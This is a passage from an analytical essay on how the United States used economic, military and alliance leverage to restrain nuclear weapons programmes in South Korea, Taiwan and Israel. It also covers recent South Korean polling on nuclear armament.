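L was still large for a country as short of energy as South Korea. Lanoszka reports that imports supplied more than half its energy by the early 1970s, up from less than a tenth. Nuclear power could ease the shortage, but the most suitable reactors ran on low-enriched uranium, and the United States supplied most of what was for sale outside the communist countries. South Korea's plans for more reactors also assumed years of American cooperation, so Washington could use this dependence without cutting off fuel deliveries.

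Other suppliers could have weakened the threat. French companies were discussing the sale of two reactors to South Korea that autumn, and Habib and Lord warned that American leverage shrank as alternative suppliers appeared. If France had offered generous loans and insisted on completing the reprocessing contract, Park might have accepted the loss of the American credits. In *The Failed Plan*, Kwanghoon Han criticizes earlier studies for not fully explaining how American influence on Seoul worked. Canada's veto over its own fuel and France's willingness to give up the contract seem to explain much of it.

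Washington also reassured Park while pressing him. Ford told him in November 1974 that American troops would stay where they were, and Kissinger later blocked Defence Department plans to reorganise them. In the model this kept q low, meaning Park could expect to keep American protection if he complied. The economic threat may have worked only because of this assurance, so its success doesn't show that threatening loans and fuel would have been enough without the alliance.

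According to Miller, Seoul had underestimated the risk of punishment. Habib and Lord had a similar impression in November 1975, when the South Koreans seemed to think Washington was bluffing. But Habib and Lord also considered the possibility that Park believed the threats and expected to buy his reactors elsewhere. In that case, he would have misjudged how much the punishment would hurt, and a clearer American warning would have made little difference.

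Seoul often complained, with some justification, that Washington was treating Japan more gently. Japan was buying a much larger reprocessing plant from France and had not yet ratified the NPT. When the United States objected to the Japanese plant in 1977, it had a legal right to block it, because nearly all of Japan's spent fuel came from uranium enriched in the United States. It nevertheless agreed that September to let the plant run for a two-year trial. Lanoszka cites one analysis that attributes the concession to the Soviet military build-up in the region and another that attributes it to Carter's unwillingness to risk the alliance. Washington had much the same leverage over fuel in both countries, but it had more to lose from a quarrel with Japan.

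### South Korean nuclear work after the cancellation

Jimmy Carter won the American presidency in November 1976 after promising to withdraw all American forces from South Korea. That month Park told his senior economic adviser to develop the nuclear industry fully but "without making much noise". In December his government founded an institute for research on reprocessing and fuel fabrication. Carter ordered the withdrawal in May 1977, with the last troops due to leave by 1982.

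President Carter wanted to tell Park Chung-hee that any move to produce nuclear weapons would end South Korea's security relationship with the United States. Lanoszka thinks this threat was empty, because Carter was already planning to withdraw US troops from South Korea. Park had little reason to believe that complying would keep them there.

South Korea depended on American finance and fuel about as much in 1977 as in 1975, but it now expected to lose American protection. The change in troop plans revived its interest in reprocessing, which suggests that economic dependence alone was not enough to suppress that interest. The revival was limited, since South Korea did not buy another reprocessing plant, and in November 1977 the Belgian company Belgonucléaire ended its contract to help with fuel fabrication. Economic pressure seems to have held back the most visible work even while Park was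 losing confidence in the alliance.

In *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, Moon and Hayes examine a June 1978 CIA report that they consider relevant to the present debate over a South Korean bomb. The CIA found that officials in the country's nuclear research community were deferring to American preferences but still thought some work should continue to keep the option open.

Carter eventually abandoned the troop withdrawal. The Pulitzer Center links the end of the official programme to that decision, several years later than Lanoszka's date of 1975. This link is hard to test because Park, who had started the programme, was assassinated in October 1979, at about the same time as the country regained confidence in the American troops. Some work continued in the 1980s, when South Korean scientists broke the country's safeguards agreements with experiments in plutonium separation and uranium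 enrichment. These experiments were far from a bomb programme, but they show that American pressure had not ended the interest in bomb material.

### Taiwan's reactor and its early promises

Taiwan's leaders had even more reason to expect the United States to abandon them. Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972, and the United States was moving towards recognising the communist government that claimed the island. In November, American intelligence analysts concluded that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device. Burr (2007), in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, reports that a research reactor Taiwan had recently bought from Canada could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. India used the same model of reactor for its 1974 test. The analysts still doubted that Taiwan would build or test a weapon, partly because it depended so heavily on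 the United States for its security.

Taiwan bought about 100 tonnes of South African uranium between 1972 and 1974, according to the Taipei Times (1999). Taiwan was also building a "hot laboratory", a shielded facility for handling highly radioactive material. A Taiwanese official said the laboratory could produce only about 15 grams of plutonium a year. At that rate, producing the eight kilograms needed for a first bomb would have taken more than 500 years, but scientists could still have used the laboratory to learn the process. The CIA concluded in 1974 that Taiwan was running its small nuclear programme "with a weapon option clearly in mind".

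The United States had already objected once, after learning in October 1973 that Taiwan had contacted Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant. A study team it sent to the island the following month warned that any ambiguity could end Taiwan's nuclear cooperation with the United States. Foreign Minister Shen Chang-huan replied that his government had "definitely dropped" the idea of buying a plant. One team member, the diplomat William Gleysteen, said privately that he could not guarantee that the decision would last.

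### The demands of 1976, 1977 and 1978

In the summer of 1976, American embassies reported that Taiwan was again negotiating for reprocessing technology. An IAEA inspection also raised suspicions about the Institute for Nuclear Energy Research, which ran the Canadian reactor. In September the United States demanded that no reprocessing take place on Taiwan. The Taiwanese government answered in writing that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Premier Chiang Ching-kuo repeated the assurance to the American ambassador, Leonard Unger, and then announced the policy publicly.

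The promise held for less than four months. In January 1977 the State Department learned that the institute was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing. American experts visited that month, and Unger thought their findings confirmed that the institute was helping to carry out a decision to acquire the means to make a nuclear explosive. Inspectors, probably from the IAEA, then found an exit from the reactor's fuel pond that the agency's safeguards did not cover. Someone could have removed spent fuel through it, though there was no evidence that anyone had.

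Taiwan had already made a promise about reprocessing, but in March 1977 the new Carter administration asked for much more. It wanted Taiwan to shut down the reactor temporarily, send its plutonium to the United States, give up enrichment and heavy-water production, and place all its present and future nuclear facilities under the two countries' nuclear agreement. Taiwan was also to avoid any work that the United States judged useful for making a nuclear explosive. Chiang gave in that April. By May his government had closed the hot laboratory, stopped the reactor and ended its deal with the Dutch firm. It told most of the institute's staff that the reactor was shut for routine maintenance.

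American technical teams returned to check the details. In December Washington set conditions for restarting the reactor, including stronger safeguards and an acceptable research programme. It also wanted Taiwan to eventually convert the reactor to low-enriched uranium, which posed a lower proliferation risk.

Yet in the summer of 1978 another American team found signs of secret work on enrichment, this time at the Chungshan Institute, a research centre with links to the military. Its director had not wanted the team to come and did not support the government's policy against nuclear weapons work. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wrote to Chiang, by then president. Chiang was furious and complained that the United States treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". Within a week, however, he gave a broader pledge that Taiwan was doing no research on enrichment, reprocessing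 or heavy-water production and had no intention of developing nuclear weapons.

The 1978 suspicions may have been exaggerated. American intelligence officials preparing a briefing at about that time found no evidence of a weapons programme or an attempt to make fissile material, though they wanted to keep a close watch on some of the research. The experiments they were judging had more than one possible use. Some scientists and officers may also have gone further than Chiang wanted. He twice invited American scientists to work in Taiwan's nuclear programme, which would have been strange if he was directing secret weapons work himself.

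Washington used civilian nuclear trade as both a threat and a reward. After March 1978, it could use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act to threaten to stop exports. Unger also wanted to strengthen Taiwanese "moderates" such as Victor Cheng, the secretary-general of Taiwan's atomic energy council, who was seeking an American licence for the island's first nuclear power plant. American officials later supported some exports because they would encourage the institute to work on the needs of Taiwan's power company. This use of trade gave people inside Taiwan their own reason to keep the programme civilian.

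The Carnegie Endowment (2007) calls the result of these three years an "incomplete success". In January 1979, just after Washington broke off diplomatic relations with Taiwan to recognise Beijing, a senior Taiwanese official told a defence symposium that the island needed nuclear weapons and should not suffer by strictly keeping its promise. Other participants objected. When American inspectors returned that May, the institute's staff cooperated fully and the inspectors found nothing suspicious.

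### Chang Hsien-yi and the shutdown of 1988

The problem returned nine years later. According to Burr, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director, disappeared with his family on holiday in early January 1988. He had been working for the CIA, which had recruited agents inside Taiwan's nuclear research establishment. Another account from the National Security Archive calls him an alleged CIA agent and dates his flight to 1987.

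American officials visited the institute soon afterwards and found a hot cell, a shielded chamber in which technicians could have separated plutonium but had not yet done so. The United States demanded that Taiwan dismantle the chamber and shut down the Canadian-supplied reactor, and that President Lee Teng-hui sign another document renouncing nuclear weapons research.

By 1988 the United States no longer had a defence treaty with Taiwan, so it could not have forced the shutdown by threatening to end one. This supports Lanoszka's view that economic and technological pressure can work without a threat to end an alliance. But Taiwan still hoped for American help in a war with China and had no other country to turn to. Burr's account does not establish what the Reagan administration threatened, so we cannot tell from this case whether fuel, arms or the hope of protection mattered most.

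### Detection, specific demands and return visits

Miller regards South Korea and Taiwan as proof that sanctions can stop a dependent state and as the cases that made American threats credible to others. Lanoszka objects that Washington pressed both governments quietly, to avoid alarming China and Japan, so other countries may not have noticed. That is true of the early stages, but the press reported on the French plant in 1975, and the Washington Post published a story about reprocessing in Taiwan in August 1976. By Lanoszka's own account, Ford said in a public speech that October that the United States had forced both countries to cancel reprocessing work. A government considering a bomb in 1977 could therefore have known about both cases.

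A more serious objection is Lanoszka's evidence that South Korea resumed suspect research after 1976 and that Taiwan did so several times. Yet neither country ever built a weapon, and by 1988 Taiwan had still not separated any plutonium in the hot cell. Miller can fairly count both cases as successes in preventing a bomb, though they look less successful at making the two governments stop wanting one.

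The earlier model can account for these relapses if p = d × s, where d is the chance that Washington detects the work and s is the chance that it punishes what it detects. Suppose s is 0.9 for the same dependent state as before, with V at 10 and L at 40. If d is only 0.2, the expected loss from continuing is 7.2, and the state goes ahead. If inspections raise d to 0.7, the expected loss is 25.2, and it stops. But its interest in the bomb, V, has not changed, so once the inspectors leave and d falls back to 0.2, it has the same reason to begin again. The numbers are invented, but they show how a government could give in to a threat it fully believed and still restart the work later.

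Washington's ability to check compliance also mattered. Seoul could not pretend to have cancelled its contract with the French, because Washington was talking to them. Taiwan's 1976 promise not to reprocess spent fuel was harder to verify, because scientists could continue small experiments or change suppliers. The Carter administration therefore named particular facilities and sent experts to inspect them. By the late 1980s these visits were not enough, and Washington relied on an agent inside Taiwan's nuclear research institute.

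Taiwan let American experts inspect its laboratories and help decide what its scientists could study because it could not risk a break with Washington. Few governments would have accepted this much intrusion. A less dependent ally could have refused the visits, which would have made it harder for the United States to find out whether there was anything to punish.

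## Israel: leverage that Washington chose not to use in full

Israel let American scientists visit its main nuclear site in the 1960s, as Taiwan later did, but it controlled what they could see. Historians think it built its first nuclear device while the visits were still going on. Israel depended on the United States for money, diplomatic support and, increasingly, weapons. Several senior officials in Washington wanted to use that dependence to stop the programme, but Presidents Johnson and Nixon held them back. Israel has never confirmed that it has the bomb. Scholars call this policy opacity, which means having nuclear weapons without testing or declaring them.

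### A French reactor in the Negev

Israel secretly began building a nuclear complex near Dimona, in the Negev desert, in 1958 (Cohen and Burr, 2006, *Israel crosses the threshold*). France, which like Israel then regarded Gamal Abdel Nasser's Egypt as an enemy, supplied the reactor and its uranium fuel. France required Israel to return the used fuel so that Israel could not extract the plutonium. But in May 1963 the French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, told President Kennedy that Israel was likely to find other uranium without such controls. A French diplomat later told the Americans that Israel was already doing so, and that France had had to buy some uranium itself before Israel could.

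American officials did not work out what Dimona was for until December 1960. The reactor, its fuel and its builders were French, so Washington had no loan to withhold or contract to cancel, unlike later in South Korea. It also had no legal claim, and the National Security Archive's *The Kennedy/Ben Gurion/Eshkol Nuclear Exchange* calls Kennedy's demands unprecedented because Israel had broken no law or agreement. Any American leverage therefore had to come from the wider relationship with Israel.

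In a January 1963 estimate, intelligence analysts warned that the Dimona reactor, at full capacity, could produce enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. Israel would also need a reprocessing plant, and the analysts could not say whether it had one. Israeli officials had said in 1961 that they planned to build such a plant and in 1962 that they did not. American scientists had toured Dimona in both years, the second time for 45 minutes. Cohen and Burr's *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* describes both tours as stage-managed.

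### Kennedy's letters of 1963

On 2 April 1963 the American ambassador, Walworth Barbour, asked Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion to let American scientists visit Dimona twice a year with full access. State Department officials insisted on two visits because scientists who came once a year could miss an entire batch of fuel. A research reactor needs new fuel about every two years, but an operator who wants as much weapon-grade plutonium as possible changes the fuel about every six months.

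Kennedy raised the subject himself that day with Shimon Peres, the deputy defence minister who ran Israel's nuclear programme and happened to be visiting the White House. Peres replied that Israel would not "introduce nuclear weapons to the region" and would certainly not be the first to do so. This became Israel's standard formula, though Peres later said he had improvised it to avoid revealing secrets or lying outright.

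Ben-Gurion tried to change the subject to the military union that Egypt, Syria and Iraq had just announced to liberate Palestine. He wrote to Kennedy proposing that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly guarantee every border in the Middle East. In a nine-page letter on 12 May, he compared Nasser to Hitler and asked for an American security agreement. Kennedy would not give an explicit guarantee because he thought it would damage relations with the Arab states. Robert Komer, his Middle East adviser, believed that Israel would go ahead with the bomb without one. The CIA reported that Ben-Gurion thought no guarantee or alliance would be enough unless Israel was also strong by itself.

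Kennedy therefore used only half of the combination Gerzhoy recommends. He threatened to weaken American support but did not offer reliable protection in return for compliance. Komer and the State Department wanted to link security assurances to a freeze on nuclear weapons and missiles in both Israel and Egypt, but the idea stalled when Nasser resisted inspections, arguing in part that Egypt had nothing to show.

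In mid-May Kennedy wrote that American support for Israel would be "seriously jeopardized" if his government could not get reliable information about Dimona. Ben-Gurion answered on 27 May that the reactor was for peaceful research and that visits could continue, but he avoided agreeing to two a year and said there was nothing to see until the reactor started up. Kennedy repeated his warning in a letter of 15 June, which called for a first visit that summer, another in June 1964 and one every six months after that. Ben-Gurion resigned on 16 June, before Barbour could deliver the letter. Some Israeli politicians thought Kennedy's pressure had contributed to the resignation, but Yitzhak Navon, Ben-Gurion's senior aide, attributed it to other political and personal problems.

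Barbour delivered almost the same letter to the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, on 5 July. Eshkol said the warning surprised him and that Israel "would do what it had to do" for its security. He also asked how Washington would react if Israel offered to consult it before starting a nuclear weapons programme at some distant date, and Barbour said he had no idea.

Eshkol did not reply until 19 August. He accepted a visit late in 1963, before the reactor started up, but did not commit to two visits a year. Under Secretary of State George Ball noticed the gaps and suggested that Kennedy answer as if Eshkol had agreed. Kennedy thanked Eshkol and did not mention the differences. Kennedy's threat had secured access to the site despite opposition from some Israeli leaders, but on weaker terms than he had said he needed.

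### What the visitors saw

Three American experts toured Dimona on 18 January 1964. They learned that the reactor had started up on 26 December, so they were too late to examine parts that nobody could reach once it was running. The Israeli atomic energy commission's Hebrew website now gives an earlier start date, July 1963.

The team found no sign of weapons work. Israeli officials acknowledged that they had 20 tons of uranium concentrate from a foreign source they would not name, probably Argentina. They said they had delayed building a small reprocessing plant, and showed the Americans a space for it about 50 feet square. In their report, which the National Security Archive has published, the experts suggested that future teams could prevent deception by coming for two days a week apart, or by dividing a larger team into two groups. They warned that even such methods "would not prove that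 the facility was being used only for peaceful purposes".

American scientists made six annual visits from 1964 to 1969. After the last, they complained that Israel had restricted them too much for a full examination and that their own government was unwilling to support a real inspection. By then the visits had failed to stop the programme. Israel had a nuclear device by 1967, according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006). A State Department paper for Johnson's talks with Eshkol in January 1968 still concluded that Israel had not started a programme to make one.

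Kennedy had threatened to reduce support if Washington lacked reliable information, so Israel could avoid the penalty by admitting visitors while it continued its work out of their sight. The United States later demanded that Taiwan shut down a reactor and a laboratory. Confirming a shutdown is much easier than confirming that a working reactor has only peaceful purposes. Israel also used the visits to argue against further demands. In July 1969 its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, told American officials that the visits already gave them a closer look at Israel's nuclear work than they had in other friendly countries.

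### The Phantom sale and the meaning of "introduce"

Israel became more dependent on American arms after its June 1967 war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan, when France restricted sales to Israel. Israel wanted 50 American F-4 Phantom jets. President Johnson and Prime Minister Eshkol discussed the jets and the new Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in January 1968 but did not formally link them, according to the National Security Archive's *The Battle over the NPT*.

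Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defence, tried to make the link that October by proposing four conditions for the sale. Israel would have to sign and ratify the NPT and allow inspections of specified sites twice a year. It would also have to agree not to acquire nuclear weapons or strategic missiles, or test or deploy the missiles it already had, without American knowledge or consent.

Warnke's negotiations with Rabin in November became an argument about what it meant to "introduce" nuclear weapons, the word Peres had used in 1963. Israel had promised in writing in 1965 that it would not be the first to introduce them into the Middle East. Rabin, giving what he called a personal view, said that a country introduced a weapon by testing it or publicly acknowledging it. Warnke said that having all the physical components was enough. Under Rabin's definition, Israel could own a complete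 arsenal without breaking its promise. Warnke said years later that this definition had convinced him Israel already had the bomb.

*DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969* (Burr and Cohen, 2014) reports that Johnson told Warnke to back off. The sale went ahead without Israel signing the NPT, and each government kept its own definition of "introducing" nuclear weapons. In its letter, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, the United States nevertheless stated that physical possession and control of nuclear arms would count as introducing them, and that a breach would create the "unusual and compelling circumstances" in which it could cancel the sale. Johnson's successor therefore still had written grounds for stopping the aircraft.

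### The options in the Nixon administration's review

Warnke stayed at the Pentagon for the first weeks of Nixon's presidency and urged the new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, to press Israel hard over its nuclear programme. Laird agreed that the programme should be stopped if at all possible. In April 1969 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a secret review called National Security Study Memorandum 40 (NSSM 40). The resulting study is in the same declassified file as Richardson (1969), *Israel's Nuclear Program*, a memorandum to Nixon from Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state.

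The State and Defence Departments both wanted Israel to sign the NPT and promise not to make nuclear weapons. Defence officials wanted to threaten the supply of conventional arms from the start. They reasoned that Israel's armed forces would not want to give up a secure supply from their preferred seller in exchange for nuclear missiles. They put the chance of avoiding a public confrontation at about 75 percent. They also thought the American position would be easy to defend, because the United States would be protecting its own interests without endangering Israel.

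State Department officials preferred to begin with persuasion and leave any penalty unstated. They argued that Israel might move even faster towards the bomb if it were short of aircraft. This is close to Lanoszka's objection to abandonment threats, although here the ally would lose weapons rather than troops. The officials also worried about using up influence that Washington might need to make Israel accept a peace settlement with the Arab states. But according to the study, the longer Washington saved its leverage for the peace talks, the harder it would be to stop a programme that was advancing quickly.

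Even the supporters of pressure had reduced their demands by this stage. At a June meeting, David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, said that Washington could "live with a secret research and development program" if Israel signed the treaty and promised not to deploy weapons. But in July he told Laird that failing to press Israel would involve the United States in "a conspiracy".

On 16 July Kissinger told Richardson that Nixon was "leery" of using the Phantoms. Three days later, in *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'*, Kissinger (1969) wrote that Israel might already have the bomb, so perhaps the most Washington could achieve was the much smaller aim of persuading it "to keep what they have secret". He also gave reasons not to tell Israel that this was the aim. Doing so would make the United States an accomplice, and Israel could still let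 the world know indirectly what it had. According to the source notes in the State Department's *The Rogers Plan*, Nixon approved the memorandum's guidance for talks with Rabin and cancelled the National Security Council meeting on the problem.

Richardson and Packard met Rabin on 29 July. They asked whether Israel would sign the NPT, whether "non-introduction" meant it would not possess nuclear weapons, and whether it would hold back its Jericho missile for three years. Richardson called a nuclear-armed Israel a direct threat to American security. But he and Packard withheld only early delivery of the first Phantoms, which Israel had asked to receive a month ahead of schedule. Rabin gave no answers and later suggested leaving the matter until Prime Minister Golda Meir came to Washington.

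### Nixon and Meir, September 1969

Nixon and Meir talked alone in the Oval Office on 26 September 1969. When Burr and Cohen reviewed the evidence in 2014, they knew of no record in either country's archives of what the two leaders had agreed. Nixon told Barbour that he had dictated a record. When a member of Kissinger's staff asked for it on behalf of the officials who had to carry out the policy, Kissinger wrote on the request that he had never seen it.

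The best evidence comes from Kissinger's memoranda to Nixon that autumn. In them, Kissinger reminded the president that he had told Meir the main American concern was that Israel make "no visible introduction" of nuclear weapons and not begin testing. This is close to first-hand evidence, since Kissinger was writing to one of the two people in the room. But Kissinger was not there and seems to have known only part of what happened, because he also told Nixon that Meir might have made a private commitment about the NPT.

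Historians mostly have to infer what Meir told Nixon. Cohen and Burr, who call their account speculation, think she probably admitted, openly or by implication, that Israel could already make nuclear weapons, and that she may have said Israel regarded them as a last resort. In 1992 Nixon said on television that he had known for certain that Israel had the bomb, but he did not say who told him. Historians also have no document in which Israel promises secrecy in return for an end to American pressure. They infer that bargain from what the two governments did next.

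In October Rabin answered the questions from July. He said Israel would not deploy strategic missiles for at least three years and would consider the treaty after its elections. On possession, he said only that Israel would not become a nuclear power. Kissinger asked how a country could become one without possessing nuclear weapons, and Rabin replied that his government preferred its own wording. Rabin then told Richardson that to introduce nuclear weapons meant changing from a "non-nuclear weapon country" into a "nuclear weapon country", and noted that this matched the NPT's language.

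Kissinger treated this assurance as a private version of the treaty's promise not to make the bomb. Its wording also allows another reading, because the NPT defines nuclear-weapon states by their past test explosions, and a country with untested bombs could therefore claim to be a non-nuclear-weapon state. Kissinger seems to have valued the ambiguity, since he told Nixon that the assurance would give the administration a reason on record for "standing down".

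On 23 February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that, in light of Nixon's talk with Meir, Israel did not intend to sign the NPT. The White House also ended the visits to Dimona without telling the officials who arranged them, and some of them were still trying to schedule another visit that June.

### Why the demand shrank as dependence grew

Israel depended more on the United States in 1969 than in 1963, yet Washington asked less of it, which suggests that dependence alone is not enough to give the United States leverage.

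| Date | What Israel wanted | What Washington asked for | What it threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1963 | A security guarantee, Hawk missiles, political support | Visits to Dimona every six months | Loss of American support |
| November 1968 | 50 Phantoms | NPT membership and no nuclear weapons | Nothing firm, though the sale could be cancelled |
| July 1969 | Early delivery of the Phantoms | NPT membership, no nuclear weapons, no Jericho deployment | Nothing explicit |
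| After September 1969 | More American arms | No test and no declaration | Nothing |

In the model used for Taiwan, s is the chance that Washington punishes a programme it has detected. Suppose detection is certain and the bomb is worth 30 to Israel. In 1963 Israel would lose 20 from a break with Washington, and s is 0.6, so the expected loss is 12 and Israel continues. By 1969 it would lose 60 from a break. If s were still 0.6, the expected loss would be 36 and Israel would stop. But if s has fallen to 0.1, the expected loss is only 6, so Israel continues even though it has three times as much to lose as in 1963. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the protector's willingness to punish has to be a separate condition of leverage.

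Domestic politics may have been one reason American will had weakened by 1969, and officials at the time mentioned it repeatedly. Kissinger warned that withholding the jets would bring "enormous political pressure" in the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts*. The administration would have had to explain its decision, and a truthful explanation would have made Israel's bomb public. Joseph Sisco, the assistant secretary of state for the region, also expected a serious domestic controversy. Kennedy had faced similar pressure in 1963, with an election approaching, but still threatened Israel, perhaps because he could do it in a secret letter. It would have been hard to hide a halt in deliveries of jets that Washington had already agreed to sell.

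Nixon and Kissinger also cared less about nonproliferation. Kissinger told two of his staff, who had come to lobby him for the NPT, that any country with serious security problems would try to get the bomb and that the United States should not interfere. In February 1969, before the review of Israel had begun, the White House forbade officials to plan pressure on any country to sign the treaty. Nixon also did not press West Germany to sign that year. Domestic support for Israel cannot explain this wider indifference, so it is unlikely to be the whole reason for Nixon's restraint towards Israel.

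It may also have been too late for pressure to work. A State Department paper for the September meeting said that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb". By then Israel had spent most of what a bomb would cost to build, which raises V in the model. If V had risen from 30 to 40, even an expected loss of 36 would no longer have outweighed it. Lateness is a good reason for giving up on a ban on possession, but it explains the decision about the Phantoms less well, because Nixon made that decision in July, when State Department officials were still asking for more evidence that Israel was producing nuclear weapons.

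Some officials doubted that pressure would work. Sisco thought that using arms deliveries as leverage would be "futile and probably counterproductive". Kissinger wrote that Israelis were "one of the few people whose survival is genuinely threatened", according to Ynetnews' *Kissinger in 1969*. This suggests that Israel would have accepted a very large loss to keep the bomb. Defence officials disagreed, and nobody can say who was right because Nixon never made the threat.

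Israel is therefore poor evidence about how a dependent state responds to a determined protector. A defender of Miller's theory could explain away any failure by saying that Washington had not really tried, so that explanation needs evidence of American reluctance that does not depend on the outcome. Such evidence exists for Israel, because Johnson gave his order to Warnke before the Phantom deal was complete and Nixon ruled out the threat before Rabin had refused anything.

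### Settling for no test and no declaration

Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, in *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement* (2015), dispute the common view that Washington made exceptions to its non-proliferation policy for Israel, South Africa and Pakistan. They argue that in all three cases it first tried to prevent the country from getting the bomb and, when that failed, settled for deals under which the country would not test or declare its weapons. In 1977, for example, South Africa abandoned what appeared to be preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert after the United States and other governments objected.

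In the model, a lesser aim is easier to achieve because a state that already has a secret bomb gains only a little more from testing it. If a test would add 3 to the bomb's value, an expected loss of 6 is enough to prevent the test but far too small to make the state give up a bomb worth 30. A ban on tests is also easier to monitor than a ban on possession or a limit that is a matter of degree.

Rabinowitz and Miller argue persuasively that American policy did not end when a country got the bomb, but it is less clear that American pressure kept Israel's bomb hidden. Peres gave Kennedy the "introduce" formula in 1963, before Kennedy had threatened anything, and it matched what Ben-Gurion was already telling Israeli newspaper editors. Ben-Gurion also told Barbour that it suited Israel if Arab governments were "worried rather than reassured" about Dimona. An open declaration might have led the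 Soviet Union to give the Arab states nuclear weapons, or encouraged Nasser to attack the reactor pre-emptively, as he had talked of doing. Israel had its own reasons to stay silent, and Nixon may have asked it only to continue a policy it had already chosen. South Africa is better evidence for American influence, because it seemed ready to test and then stopped.

Secrecy also benefited Washington, because an open Israeli bomb would have shown every other ally that the United States could tolerate one. The allies' uncertainty may have helped when American diplomats confronted South Korea and Taiwan a few years later. But the United States had to help keep the secret. When a congressman asked in October 1975 what the State Department knew, its officials did not want to repeat the CIA's view that Israel had already produced nuclear weapons, because they feared that their answer, if leaked,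 "would have the effect of fact".

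## How leverage wears out

Nixon could have withheld a great deal from Israel in 1969 but chose not to. Leverage can also fail under a president who is determined to use it, if the ally comes to want the bomb more or need the United States less. American behaviour can cause both changes. An ally that expects to lose American protection whatever it does has little reason to give up a bomb to keep that protection. Governments that have watched Washington impose sanctions freely may find ways around them or stop believing that good conduct will end them.

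### An ally that expects abandonment

The dependent ally in the earlier example valued a bomb at 10, stood to lose 40 and saw a 0.6 chance of punishment, so it did not build one. Suppose it now concludes that American troops will leave within a few years whatever it does. The bomb's value, V, rises from 10 to 30 because the ally expects to fight alone. The potential loss, L, falls from 40 to 15 because Washington can no longer threaten to withdraw protection the ally already expects to lose, only fuel, loans and trade. The table shows the effect of each change, again with invented numbers.

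| The ally's view | V | L | p × L when p is 0.6 | Decision | p needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts American protection | 10 | 40 | 24 | Abstains | Above 0.25 |
| Wants the bomb more | 30 | 40 | 24 | Starts | Above 0.75 |
| Has less to lose | 10 | 15 | 9 | Starts | Above 0.67 |
| Both | 30 | 15 | 9 | Starts | Impossible |

If only one of these changes happens, a 0.6 chance of punishment no longer deters the ally, but Washington could still deter it by making punishment more likely. If both happen, the ally goes ahead even if punishment is certain, as the isolated state did. Economic pressure, which Lanoszka prefers to threats of abandonment, also fails here, because a certain loss of 15 would stop a state that valued the bomb at 10 but not one that valued it at 30.

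Formal guarantees may not prevent this. Lanoszka describes a meeting in mid-1977 at which a South Korean nuclear scientist told the American ambassador that giving South Korea the same nuclear umbrella as Japan would keep it from nuclear weapons work. The ambassador thought this made no sense, because South Korea already had an alliance treaty and American nuclear weapons on its soil. But President Carter was planning to withdraw American ground troops, and the scientist apparently no longer saw what remained as protection.

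### What South Koreans tell pollsters

In August 2026 Gallup Korea asked 1,001 adults whether South Korea should have its own nuclear weapons; 65 percent agreed and 30 percent disagreed (The Korea Times, *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament*, 2026). Bloomberg, quoted in Goddard's *Majority of South Koreans Want Nuclear Arms* (2026), linked the result to doubts about American guarantees after President Trump unilaterally curtailed joint military exercises. Curtailing exercises is a much smaller step than the troop withdrawals that Lanoszka thinks drive allies towards the bomb.

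The Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, has polled South Koreans about an "indigenous" nuclear capability since 2010. Support rose from 70.9 percent in 2024 to 76.2 percent in March 2025 (*South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2025*) and reached a record 80 percent in February 2026 (*South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2026*). The answers depend heavily on whether the question mentions drawbacks.

| What respondents considered, February 2026 | In favour |
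|---|---|
| South Korea's own nuclear weapons, no cost stated | 80% |
| The same, with international sanctions | 63% |
| The same, with the burden of building facilities at home | 54.1% |
| The same, with the withdrawal of American troops | 52.2% |

The prospect of sanctions reduced support more steeply in a 2023 survey by the Korea Institute for National Unification, a government-funded body. About 60 percent of respondents favoured nuclear weapons, but only 36 to 37 percent did if sanctions followed, according to Asia Business Daily's *60% of Citizens Support Nuclear Armament*. Gallup and Asan used different questions and methods, so the difference between Gallup's 65 percent and Asan's 80 percent is not evidence that support dropped between February and August.

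Doubt about American protection does not explain these figures well. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Asan's respondents who were confident that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend South Korea rose by about ten points to 59.1 percent, yet support for a South Korean bomb also rose. These national averages could still hide a link between doubt and support, since the people who gained confidence may not be the ones who began to favour a bomb. Fear of attack does not fully explain the figures either. Among Gallup's respondents who saw no risk of North Korea starting a war, 58 percent still wanted the bomb.

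The consequences that the Asan survey asked about bear more directly on leverage. The prospect of losing American troops reduced support by 28 points and the prospect of sanctions reduced it by 17, so protection still seems to be what South Koreans would most hate to lose. But a small majority said they would accept even the loss of the troops. Accepting that in a survey is easy, and a president who actually faced it might well decide differently.

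### Submarines and enrichment

The Asan Institute divides South Korean commentators into three camps. One wants a national bomb, another wants the United States to bring back its tactical nuclear weapons, and the third wants to hedge through latency, the ability to build a bomb quickly. The government has not adopted the proposal for a national bomb. It says it remains committed to the NPT, and it has asked Washington for nuclear-powered submarines and for permission to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel.

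President Trump agreed to much of this when he met President Lee Jae Myung in October 2025. In the joint fact sheet, the United States approved the submarines and said that it "supports the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea (quoted in International Panel on Fissile Materials, *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors*, 2025). Fifty years earlier, Kissinger had put the Kori-2 loan at risk to stop Park from buying a reprocessing plant.

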